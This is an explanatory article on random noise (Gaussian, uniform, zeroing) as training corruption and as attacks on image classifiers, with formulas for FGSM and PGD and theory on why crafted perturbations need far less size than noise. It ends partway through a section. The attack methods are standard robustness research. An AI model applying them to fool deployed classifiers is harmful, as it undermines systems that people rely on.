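# Gaussian noise, uniform noise and random zeroing as training noise and as attacks on classifiers

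## What are the three random corruptions, and what is a crafted perturbation?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "lorry". Since the late 1980s, researchers have deliberately damaged classifiers' inputs. Training on damaged copies can make a classifier more accurate on new, clean inputs, and testing on damaged copies shows how easily its answers change. Random damage is the easiest to produce. The three random corruptions are adding Gaussian noise to every input value, adding uniform noise to every input value, and setting randomly chosen values to zero. Each draws its changes from a fixed distribution, without using the model. A crafted perturbation, or adversarial perturbation, is a change computed from a particular model to make that model err. The main question about all three noises is how far resistance to random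 damage implies resistance to crafted damage.

Most of the evidence concerns images, which a classifier receives as lists of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, giving d = 3,072 values. The stored values run from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide them by 255, as Geras and Sutton did in *Scheduled Denoising Autoencoders* (2014), so that 0 means no light and 1 means full intensity. Below, x is a clean image, xᵢ is one of its values and x̃ is the corrupted copy.

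### The corruptions

Gaussian noise adds an independent draw from a normal distribution to each value:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + nᵢ, with nᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

The standard deviation σ is the only parameter of Gaussian noise. About two thirds of the changes are smaller than σ, and the rest have no upper limit.

Uniform noise does have a limit. Every amount between −a and a is equally likely:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + uᵢ, with uᵢ ~ U(−a, a)

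Uniform noise is less common than Gaussian noise in the older work on training. It serves as a control in experiments on attacks, for instance in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where the noise and the attack have the same limit on how much they can change a pixel.

Random zeroing leaves most values alone and wipes out the others:

x̃ᵢ = 0 with probability p, and x̃ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

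Random zeroing is also called masking noise, blankout noise, pixel dropping or ablation, depending on the paper. Geras and Sutton zero each value independently, as in the formula. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) instead zeroes a fixed number of values per input. The difference hardly matters for images, because at p = 0.1 independent zeroing removes about 307 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with a standard deviation of about 17.

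Salt-and-pepper noise, like random zeroing, picks a random fraction of the values, but it sets each one to the minimum or maximum of the range with equal probability. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010) point out in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* that both drastically corrupt a few values and leave the others intact, so only the surrounding values can help to recover the lost ones. Gaussian and uniform noise, by contrast, leave some trace of every value.

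Clipping changes what these formulas do. Adding a draw of −0.07 to a black pixel at 0 gives −0.07, which no ordinary image can contain, so researchers usually replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. This shrinks the corruption by an amount that depends on the image. On a mid-grey image with σ = 0.1, clipping almost never applies. On an image of pure black and pure white, it cancels half of all the draws, which halves the average squared change. The noise also stops averaging out to zero, because black pixels can only get lighter and white ones only darker. Two experiments with the same σ therefore apply different noise if only one uses clipping. The difference is largest on data such as MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

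The effect of zeroing also depends on what colour 0 represents. If values run from 0 to 1, zeroing all three channels of a pixel turns it black, while zeroing a single channel changes its colour. Many pipelines, however, subtract the average value or rescale the range to run from −1 to 1 before the image enters the network. Zero then lies near the middle of the range, so zeroing all three channels turns the pixel roughly mid-grey. This is usually a gentler corruption, because replacing a set of values with their average gives a smaller squared change than replacing them with any other constant. Some encodings use 0 for white, so zeroing adds white specks, or "salt", to the image, as Vincent and colleagues noted in 2008. Zeroing doesn't change values that are already 0, so on a mostly blank page in such an encoding, p = 0.25 alters far fewer than a quarter of the values.

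### Classifiers, gradients and attacks

A neural-network classifier computes a probability for each class from the input x and the network's parameters θ, and predicts the most probable class. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct class y. The most common loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. It is close to 0 when the model is confident and right, and large when the model is confident and wrong. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. An attack keeps θ fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes this gradient in one backward pass.

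Each image can be pictured as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes. A perturbation moves the image to a different point, and the prediction changes if that point is in another class's region. Random noise moves the image in a direction unrelated to the boundary, so its effects on the model's scores largely cancel, while a crafted perturbation moves the image toward the boundary.

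The simplest way to aim is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every value moves by the same amount ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the most damaging change possible under a limit of ε per value. For a deep network, it only approximates the most damaging change, but it is still effective. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a maxout network's error rate to 89.4%, whereas networks of this kind misclassified about 1% of clean digits.

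Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step by many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection: whenever a step leaves the set of allowed images, Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed one. For a limit of ε per value, the allowed set is a box around the clean image. The attack recomputes the gradient at each step and so can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM overshoots. Mądry and colleagues started it from random points in the box, which is to say from the clean image plus uniform noise with a = ε. They ran it from 100,000 such points for each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.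 They also conceded that isolated, much worse points could exist which gradient steps rarely find.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each update an attack perturbs the training inputs against the current state of the model, and the model then learns from the perturbed inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues express the goal as

minimise over θ the average, over training examples, of max L(θ, x + δ, y)

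where the maximum runs over all allowed perturbations δ. Noise training, which means training on randomly corrupted copies with their labels unchanged, has almost the same formula, with the average over random δ in place of the maximum. An average can be low while a few values of δ still produce a very high loss, and an attack needs only one of them.

The standard measure of the result is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack and size limit. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their maxout network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM inputs in 2014, its error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, a robust accuracy of about 82%. That figure is for a one-step attack on digits. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD because earlier work had shown the weaknesses of training against a one-step attack.

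### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Four measures of a perturbation's size are common. The ℓ0 size is the number of values that change. The ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change. FGSM and PGD, as written above, keep the perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit.

The typical ℓ2 length of each corruption is about the square root of the average squared change, summed over all d values. For Gaussian noise, the average squared change to one value is σ², so the length is about σ√d. For uniform noise it is a²/3, so the length is about a√(d/3). Random zeroing sets xᵢ to zero with probability p, so the average squared change is p·xᵢ² and the length is about √(p · Σxᵢ²). With thousands of values, the actual length stays close to these figures. For Gaussian noise on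 a CIFAR-10 image, its standard deviation is a little over 1% of the typical length.

The table gives them for d = 3,072 and values between 0 and 1, without clipping. The limit of 8/255, about 0.031, is eight of the 255 brightness steps in a stored image and a very common choice in attacks on CIFAR-10. For random zeroing, the length depends on the picture, so that row assumes a plain grey one with every value at 0.5.

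| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 3,072 | 245 | 5.5 | about 0.37 |
| Uniform noise, a = 8/255 | 3,072 | 48 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
| Random zeroing, p = 0.1 | 307 | 154 | 8.8 | 0.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 3,072 | 96 | 1.7 | 0.031 |

Uniform noise and FGSM have the same ℓ∞ size here, but FGSM is 1.7 times as large in ℓ2 because it moves every value to the limit, while uniform noise moves most values only part of the way. Raising a to about 14/255 would make the noise match FGSM in ℓ2, but it would then exceed the ℓ∞ limit. Random zeroing is the smallest of the four by ℓ0 and the largest by ℓ2 and ℓ∞. So a claim that an attack does more damage than noise "of the same size" is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure of size.

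The units of ε also matter. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on data preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their ε is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, and is not comparable to an ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 until it is converted.

### How noise became a standard part of training

The corruptions are about 25 years older than the attacks. Vincent et al. (2010) trace the idea of training a network on noisy inputs to two 1988 publications. The purpose was to improve generalization, meaning accuracy on new data. *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise* (Koistinen and Holmström, 1991) describes the method as making artificial training vectors by adding noise to the originals. A year later, *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) called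 it a commonly used heuristic. The usual procedure, described in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995), adds a new random vector to each training input every time the input is presented to the network. The noise smears out each data point, which makes it harder for the network to fit individual points exactly. Bishop also showed that small noise acts like a penalty on the network's gradients.

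Random zeroing owes much of its popularity to the denoising autoencoder, which Vincent and colleagues introduced in 2008. An autoencoder is a network that encodes its input in a hidden layer and then rebuilds the input from that layer. If the hidden layer is at least as large as the input, the network can succeed by copying, without learning anything useful. The denoising version receives the corrupted copy x̃ but has to rebuild the clean x, so copying no longer works. To fill in a zeroed pixel, the network has to use the dependencies between pixels. After this training, the decoder, which is the part that rebuilds the input, is discarded, and the hidden layer becomes the first layer of a classifier. Further layers can be trained and added in the same way. The classifier is then trained as usual on clean, labelled inputs.

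The evidence that this produces useful features is good for its time. Vincent and colleagues tested it in 2010 on ten classification problems, nine of them with small black-and-white or grey images. On the hardest, rotated digits on top of photographic backgrounds, a network with three hidden layers had an error rate of 43.8% after pretraining with a quarter of the values zeroed, compared with 51.9% after pretraining without corruption. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 on patches of natural images, the hidden units learned to detect oriented edges; a conventional penalty on large weights did not have this effect at any of the ten strengths tested. The type of noise made little difference on rotated digits without a background, where the error rate was 8.9% with Gaussian noise, 9.3% with salt-and-pepper noise and 9.5% with zeroing, compared with 10.3% without corruption. On digits over a background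 of random pixels, however, Gaussian noise gave no gain.

Geras and Sutton found the same kind of benefit on CIFAR-10 in 2014. A linear classifier had an error rate of 59.8% on raw pixels and 38.6% on features from their best ordinary denoising autoencoder. These error rates are now only of historical interest. Chen, Wu and colleagues listed Gaussian noise and zeroing as the two common ways to corrupt an input in *Contractive De-noising Auto-encoder* (2013).

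These results do not support noise training in general. When Vincent and colleagues trained classifiers directly on randomly zeroed inputs, accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell, and the gains were clearly smaller than those from denoising pretraining.

None of these experiments included an attack. The "robust features" in the 2008 paper's title change little when part of the input is destroyed at random, which does not mean they hold up when an adversary chooses the change. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that pretraining and other general-purpose aids to generalization did not significantly reduce vulnerability to crafted perturbations, though they did not single out denoising pretraining.

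## Why must random noise be so much larger than a crafted perturbation to change a prediction?

A linear classifier with two classes is simple enough for an exact answer. It computes a score

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

with one weight wᵢ for each input value and a constant b. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, so the decision boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero. Take a clean image with a positive score. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the prediction flips once a negative change outweighs s(x). What matters is how large the sum w·δ gets when the entries of δ are random, and how large it gets when an attacker picks them.

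### Gaussian and uniform noise on a linear score

Gaussian noise changes the score by Σwᵢnᵢ. Each term has mean 0 and variance σ²wᵢ², and because the draws are independent, the variances add up to σ²‖w‖₂², where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The change in score therefore has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖₂. A uniform draw has variance a²/3, so under uniform noise the change in score has a standard deviation of a‖w‖₂/√3. A sum of thousands of small independent terms is close to normal whatever the distribution of each term, unless a few weights dominate. Uniform noise therefore affects this classifier almost exactly as Gaussian noise with σ = a/√3 does.

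FGSM moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the score, so none of the changes cancel. The score drops by a total of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose all the weights have the same absolute value c. Then ‖w‖₁ = cd, while ‖w‖₂ is only c√d. If the noise and the attack have the same limit per value (a = ε), the crafted shift divided by the standard deviation of the uniform noise's shift is

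εcd ÷ (εc√d/√3) = √(3d)

For a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, FGSM shifts the score by √(3d) times the standard deviation of the shift from uniform noise with the same limit. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, this ratio is 96. Suppose FGSM can just barely change the prediction by moving every value one brightness step out of 255. Uniform noise with the same limit could change it only by drawing the extreme value, with the right sign, at all 3,072 positions. For even 1% of noisy copies to cross the boundary, the noise needs a limit of about 41 steps. If the attack needs eight steps, the noise needs about 330, which is more than the whole brightness range.

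Equal weights are the best case for FGSM. If the weights are independent normal draws, the factor of 96 drops to about 77. If only one weight differs from zero, it drops to √3, because the classifier then uses only one input value. The gap arises because the classifier combines many weak pieces of evidence, and an attacker can shift each one slightly.

When the noise and the crafted perturbation are matched in ℓ2 length, the ratio of their effects no longer depends on the weights. The most damaging perturbation of length r points straight at the boundary and lowers the score by r‖w‖₂. Gaussian noise with typical length r has σ = r/√d, so it shifts the score with a standard deviation of r‖w‖₂/√d. The crafted perturbation's shift is √d times as large as this standard deviation, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10.

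### Random zeroing on a linear score

Zeroing multiplies each input value by a random switch that is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The switch has mean 1 − p and variance p(1 − p). Input i contributes wᵢxᵢ to the score, so the corrupted score has

mean (1 − p)w·x + b and variance p(1 − p)Σwᵢ²xᵢ²

Unlike the two additive noises, zeroing changes the average score, because it shrinks w·x towards zero on average and leaves b unchanged. If b = 0, the average keeps its sign at any p below 1, and only the random spread can flip the class. A large b can make moderate zeroing harmful even for typical random draws. With w·x = 5 and b = −4.5, the clean score is 0.5, but at p = 0.1 the average score is 0, and about half of the corrupted copies are misclassified.

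Suppose b = 0 and there are 1,000 inputs. Fifty contribute +0.1 each, and the other 950 contribute equally to a total of −3, so the clean score is 2. Zeroing a random 10% removes about five of the fifty helpful inputs and 95 of the others. The average score falls to 1.8, with a standard deviation of √(0.09 × 0.51) ≈ 0.21, so the boundary is more than eight standard deviations away. An attacker who chooses which inputs to zero can flip the prediction by removing 21 of the helpful ones, which lowers the score to −0.1. Random zeroing has to remove about 59% of all inputs, or roughly 590, before even 1% of the corrupted copies flip.

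Unlike FGSM, deletion can only remove contributions to the score. If all 1,000 contributions were positive and b were 0, no choice of deletions could make the score negative. Deletion works well when a minority of inputs determines the prediction and the rest favour the other class. The contributions wᵢxᵢ also depend on which colour is encoded as 0, so re-encoding the images and adjusting b to match can change the damage from deletion without changing any clean score.

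### What linear theory predicts about images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √d gap for linear classifiers with explicit constants. They bounded the greatest length at which at most a share μ of random perturbations change the prediction. For any μ below 1/12, that length is, on average over the data, between √d/√(2 ln(2/μ)) and √d/√(1 − 12μ) times the distance to the boundary. At μ = 1%, the limits are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. For images with 2,500 values, random perturbations must therefore be on average at least 15 times as long as the shortest crafted one to change the prediction more than 1% of the time.

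Their toy problem also shows why a perfectly accurate classifier can have a boundary very close to its data. Each image contains one bright line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. A small constant is added to every pixel of the vertical images and subtracted from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier cannot detect orientation here, so the best it can do is sum the pixels and use the slight difference in brightness. This classifies every image correctly, but if the constant is 0.1/√d, a perturbation of length 0.1 is enough to change the prediction for any image, whatever its size. The classifier's tolerance to random noise, meanwhile, grows with √d. For images of two by two pixels, a quadratic classifier can detect orientation, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation of length 0.71. Testing with random noise reveals little of this difference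 in robustness, because in high dimensions even the classifier that uses brightness tolerates a lot of noise.

### Curved boundaries

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and the linear results carry over only where the curvature is small. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how small it must be. They also studied "semi-random" noise, which covers the cases between random noise and an attack. In these cases, m directions in input space are chosen at random, and the attacker then finds the shortest combination of them that changes the prediction. With m = 1, the attacker can only choose how far to move along one random line, and with m equal to the input dimension d, there is no restriction.

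For a flat boundary at distance r, the attacker needs a length of about

r·√(d/m)

The shortest route to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. A unit vector in that direction, projected onto m random directions, keeps a squared length of about m/d, so the best allowed direction approaches the boundary at only √(m/d) of the full rate. For m = 1 this gives the √d factor for pure noise, though with a wide spread, because a single random line can be well or poorly aligned with the perpendicular. For m of 250 or more, the true length stays within about 15% of the formula with high probability.

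Because the square root grows slowly, an attacker who controls even a few dimensions can use a much smaller perturbation than random noise would need. Controlling a random 1% of the dimensions reduces the necessary length from √d times the minimum to 10 times. For CIFAR-10, that is about 31 directions, and the factor falls from 55 to 10. Fawzi and colleagues changed a network's prediction with a perturbation made up entirely of shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", too faint to see in the image.

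Their curvature condition uses balls. At each point of the boundary between two classes, take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely inside one class's region, and do the same on the other side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest ball obtained this way anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. The theorem for curved boundaries needs

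κ·r ≤ (0.2/ζ)·(m/d)

where ζ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on m and on how certain the result has to be. Under this condition the √(d/m) law still holds, up to factors between 0.875 and 1.45 on top of the spread in the linear case. Junctions where three classes meet may be sharp, because the condition applies to each pair of classes separately and exempts classes whose boundary is far away.

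This requirement is severe. For pure noise on CIFAR-10 (m = 1), every ball must have a radius at least 15,360 times the distance from the image to the boundary. If that distance is 0.2, the radius must exceed 3,000, while the cube containing all possible CIFAR-10 images measures only 55 from corner to corner. In effect, the theorem covers boundaries with no noticeable bend within the space of images. The condition is only sufficient, though, so real networks may follow the law without meeting it.

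Measurements suggest that real networks follow the √(d/m) scaling, at least over the range tested. Fawzi and colleagues tested LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet photographs. For each of 1,000 random images, they searched for the shortest perturbation overall and the shortest within m random directions. They then divided the second length by the first, and the result by √(d/m). A perfect fit gives 1, and the averages ranged from 1.00 to 1.10, with the largest for LeNet on CIFAR-10. But the smallest m was d/100, which gives the attacker about 31 directions on CIFAR-10 and some 1,500 on ImageNet. The evidence for pure noise was weaker. On a photograph of a cauliflower, VGG-F changed its prediction to "artichoke" under clearly visible noise, and under a much fainter perturbation when the attacker could combine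 ten random directions.

They also did not measure κ, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional slices through the decision boundaries, which looked nearly flat except where a third class appeared. Each slice shows curvature in only one plane, and a boundary in 3,072 dimensions can curve strongly in a few planes that a random slice is unlikely to include.

### Other shapes of noise

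That work treated random directions of a given ℓ2 length. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the comparison to noise drawn uniformly from all perturbations below a given ℓp size, where p = 1, 2 and ∞ give the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes. The uniform noise of this report is the case p = ∞. For a linear classifier, the ratio between the noise size that causes a small fixed share of errors and the smallest crafted perturbation, both measured in ℓp, is of the order

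d^(1/p)·‖w‖ₚ′/‖w‖₂, with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1

For p = 2 this is √d again. For p = ∞ it is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the same ratio that determined the gap between FGSM and uniform noise above. That ratio is about 0.8√d when w points in a random direction.

For p = 1 the gap widens to about √(2d ln d), or 222 for CIFAR-10. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget can put all of it on the pixel with the largest weight, while random noise almost never concentrates there. Franceschi and colleagues use this case to model salt-and-pepper noise. The match is loose because uniform draws of limited ℓ1 size change every value, most of them slightly, while salt-and-pepper noise leaves most values untouched.

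They also replaced the curvature condition with a more local one. Near the boundary point closest to the image, the boundary only has to lie between two parallel flat surfaces, one slightly nearer to the image than that point and one slightly farther away. It need not be smooth, so the condition can apply to the many networks whose boundaries are made of flat pieces joined at creases. But the boundary has to stay between the two surfaces as far out as the noise reaches, which for ℓ2 noise means over a region around √d times as wide as the distance from the image to the boundary.

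To test the result, Franceschi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and fitted one constant to its behaviour in noise. They then used the same constant to predict how much noise VGG-19 would tolerate on 200 ImageNet photographs before 1.5% of the noisy copies changed class. The predictions were accurate for every p they tried. This is better evidence than fitting the constant to VGG-19 itself, because they set it without using VGG-19's behaviour in noise.

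Rounding pixel values to a few levels produces roughly uniform errors, so the theory also predicts how coarsely an image can be stored before the predicted label changes. Three bits per value, or eight brightness levels, were enough to preserve VGG-19's prediction for most of 8,000 photographs.

Real noise can also favour some directions over others. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled to a fixed total variance, the factor √d becomes ‖w‖₂/‖√Σw‖₂, which is small if the noise is concentrated in directions where the classifier is sensitive. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels and predicted a ratio between ½√d and 2√d. The prediction mostly held for VGG-19, but images with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more noise than the predicted upper limit. They think this is probably because white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise isn't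 random with respect to what the network has learned.

### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the calculation around. Instead of predicting the effect of noise from the distance to the boundary, they estimated the distance from the effect of noise. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to a flat boundary matters, and for Gaussian noise that part is a single normal draw with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at distance r, the share of noisy copies that cross it is μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below t. Solving for r gives

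r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues call this the half-space model, because the errors fill the space on the far side of a plane. Their example is a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the clean point. That distance is the same in any dimension, but noisy copies land farther away as the dimension grows. In three dimensions a typical copy is 0.17 from the clean point, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 it is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

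The noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius 5.54 around the clean image, and the boundary can be pictured as a plane that cuts a cap off this sphere. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface has to pass very near the centre.

Lowering the error rate moves the plane outward very slowly. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance to the plane, from 0.23 to 0.48. Even for strong noise with σ = 0.6, the error rate has to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error is more than 5 away.

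Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like this. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error and measured its distance r. They tested ordinary networks, networks trained on Gaussian noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most of the points were close to the line r = 2.33σ. Both kinds of training raised σ and r together. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the line, and its nearest errors were farther away than expected from its performance on noise.

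Each point in these plots shows medians over 50 images, which hides the greater variation among single images. The search also stopped at a distance of 1, and PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter. For one CIFAR-10 image, 1.7% of copies with noise of σ = 0.05 were misclassified. The formula gives a distance of 0.11 for that error rate, and PGD found an error at 0.12. When Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of the noise errors for this image, the average was itself an error, at distance 0.33, although a typical single noise error was about 2.8 away. A flat boundary would produce this result, because averaging cancels the parts of the noise that run along the boundary and keeps the part that points across it.

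When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle, in good agreement with the 0.189 found by a PGD attack targeting that class. But an attack that could target any class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the classifier would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". So either noise caused far more errors on this photograph than the 0.1% labelled "miniature poodle", or the boundary with "indri" is not flat at the scale of the noise.

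MNIST is a clear exception. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstands small crafted perturbations but does worse in noise than an ordinary network. At σ = 0.3 it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise (the black half of salt-and-pepper noise) on a fifth of the pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a behavior noticed in earlier work, in which the network learns to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. A threshold removes any change too small to cross it, so a crafted perturbation with a small limit per pixel has little effect. Gaussian noise has no such limit and pushes many pixels across. The boundary is then far from flat, and the half-space formula fails. Thresholding suits digits that are nearly all black and white, but it would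 destroy most of the information in an ordinary photograph.

### A guarantee for noisy images

A related result holds for any classifier. Let E be the set of misclassified inputs, and let μ be the share of Gaussian-noise copies of a clean image that fall in E, with μ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Christer Borell published in 1975, implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest misclassified input is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distance equals this bound when E is a half-space and is smaller for any other shape. If 1% of copies at σ = 0.1 are misclassified, at least half of all copies are within 0.23 of a misclassified input, although they are 5.54 from the clean image.

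The guarantee covers the noisy copies but not the clean image. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier could err only on inputs more than 5.71 away from some clean image. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies land that far out, so the error rate is the same as before. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, while the clean image has no error within 5.71. The inequality allows such a classifier. Drawing a conclusion about the clean image from its noisy copies requires assuming that the boundary is nearly flat, an assumption based on measurements.

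Ford and colleagues also checked how close real networks come to the limit. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD for 200 steps from each one. In all five networks, the median distances to an error were close to the largest that the inequality allows for the observed error rates. The errors therefore could not be much farther from noisy images without also being rarer. They also concluded that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better on this measure mainly because it had a lower error rate in noise.

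### Why random sampling rarely finds the errors

Ford and colleagues concluded that errors on noisy inputs and adversarial examples are two manifestations of the same phenomenon. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues seem to conclude the opposite in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023, revised 2024). They describe classifiers that are almost immune to large random perturbations but are fooled by tiny crafted ones.

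Their first theorem concerns a point at distance r from a flat boundary and random samples drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around it, with R at least as large as r. The probability that a sample is on the other side of the boundary is at most

½·(1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

For fixed r and R, this bound falls exponentially with the dimension. On CIFAR-10, it is about one in ten million when the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, and below 10⁻²⁷ when the radius is five times that distance. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for randomly drawn data and for boundaries with limited unevenness.

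The two calculations are the same, except that Sutton and colleagues fix the total length R of the noise, while Ford and colleagues fix its standard deviation σ per pixel. In a high-dimensional ball nearly all the volume is close to the surface, so a typical sample has length close to R, which spread over d values gives each a standard deviation of about σ = R/√d. Substituting this into the bound gives approximately ½·exp(−r²/2σ²), which no longer depends on d. This is the usual estimate for the tail of a normal distribution, and Ford and colleagues' formula uses the exact tail. With R fixed, the noise per pixel shrinks as images get larger, and errors become exponentially rare. With σ fixed, the total length grows with √d, and the error rate depends only on r/σ. Sutton and colleagues note that Gaussian noise and noise drawn from a cube behave like samples from a ball whose radius grows with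 √d, and that the same caution applies to noise with a fixed ℓ∞ limit.

Sutton and colleagues argue that any method that searches for weaknesses by random sampling needs exponentially more samples as the dimension grows. That follows if the total length of the noise stays fixed, but not if σ does. If 1% of noisy copies are misclassified at a given σ, about a hundred samples are enough to expect one error, whatever the size of the image.

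The flat-boundary bound also underestimates how often noise causes errors in practice. With noise ten times as long as the crafted perturbation, about 41% of the attackable CIFAR-10 images in the experiments failed on at least one of 2,000 random samples, while under the bound at most about one image in 5,000 would fail. Bent boundaries could explain this, as could an attack that overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the nearest error were actually at about 0.63 times the distance the attack found, a flat boundary would produce failures at roughly the observed rate.

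Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the contrast between noise and attack disappears. They model two classes as the two halves of a ball. In high dimensions, nearly all the points in a half-ball are close to its flat face, at a distance that shrinks like 1/√d. If a gap separates the halves, noise of fixed length causes errors exponentially rarely. If the halves touch, the distance to the boundary shrinks as fast as the noise per value, and the share of noisy points that cross the boundary stays above a fixed level in every dimension. A margin that doesn't shrink with the dimension therefore protects against random noise of fixed length, but random tests won't reveal that a crafted perturbation only slightly longer than the margin would succeed.

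Ford's claim still holds in the sense that noise and attacks run into the same set of errors. A noise test measures how much of the surrounding space those errors fill, while an attack measures the distance to the nearest one. When the decision boundary is roughly flat, either measurement determines the other, but a small change in distance corresponds to an enormous change in volume. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier makes no mistakes on 100,000 noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. Its error rate on such copies is then probably below 0.003%, but a flat boundary could still be as close as 0.40. FGSM with ε = 8/255 moves an image by 1.7. For a flat boundary to be that far away, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to be below 10⁻⁶⁴, which is far too small to confirm by sampling.

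## How do the three noises compare with crafted perturbations when used as attacks?

An attacker can use random noise by drawing new samples until the model makes a mistake. This requires only the model's predictions, not its gradients, but the noise usually needs a norm tens or hundreds of times that of a crafted perturbation. The measured ratio depends on the network and on how the experimenter searches for errors and counts them.

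### Searching for the smallest noise, or fixing its size

*Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) is a Python package that runs many attacks on the same model and measures each by the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. It searches for the lowest level of Gaussian, uniform or salt-and-pepper noise that changes the class, and for the smallest ε at which FGSM does so, so the noise and FGSM results are directly comparable. Each result is an upper limit on the smallest perturbation that would work, because the true minimum is nearly impossible to find in practice. Rauber and colleagues therefore recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation they find.

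The alternative is to fix the size in advance, draw many samples and count the errors. An experimenter can then report the share of draws that change the prediction, or the share of images for which at least one draw does. These numbers can be far apart. If a single draw flips an image with probability q, the probability that at least one of n draws flips it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

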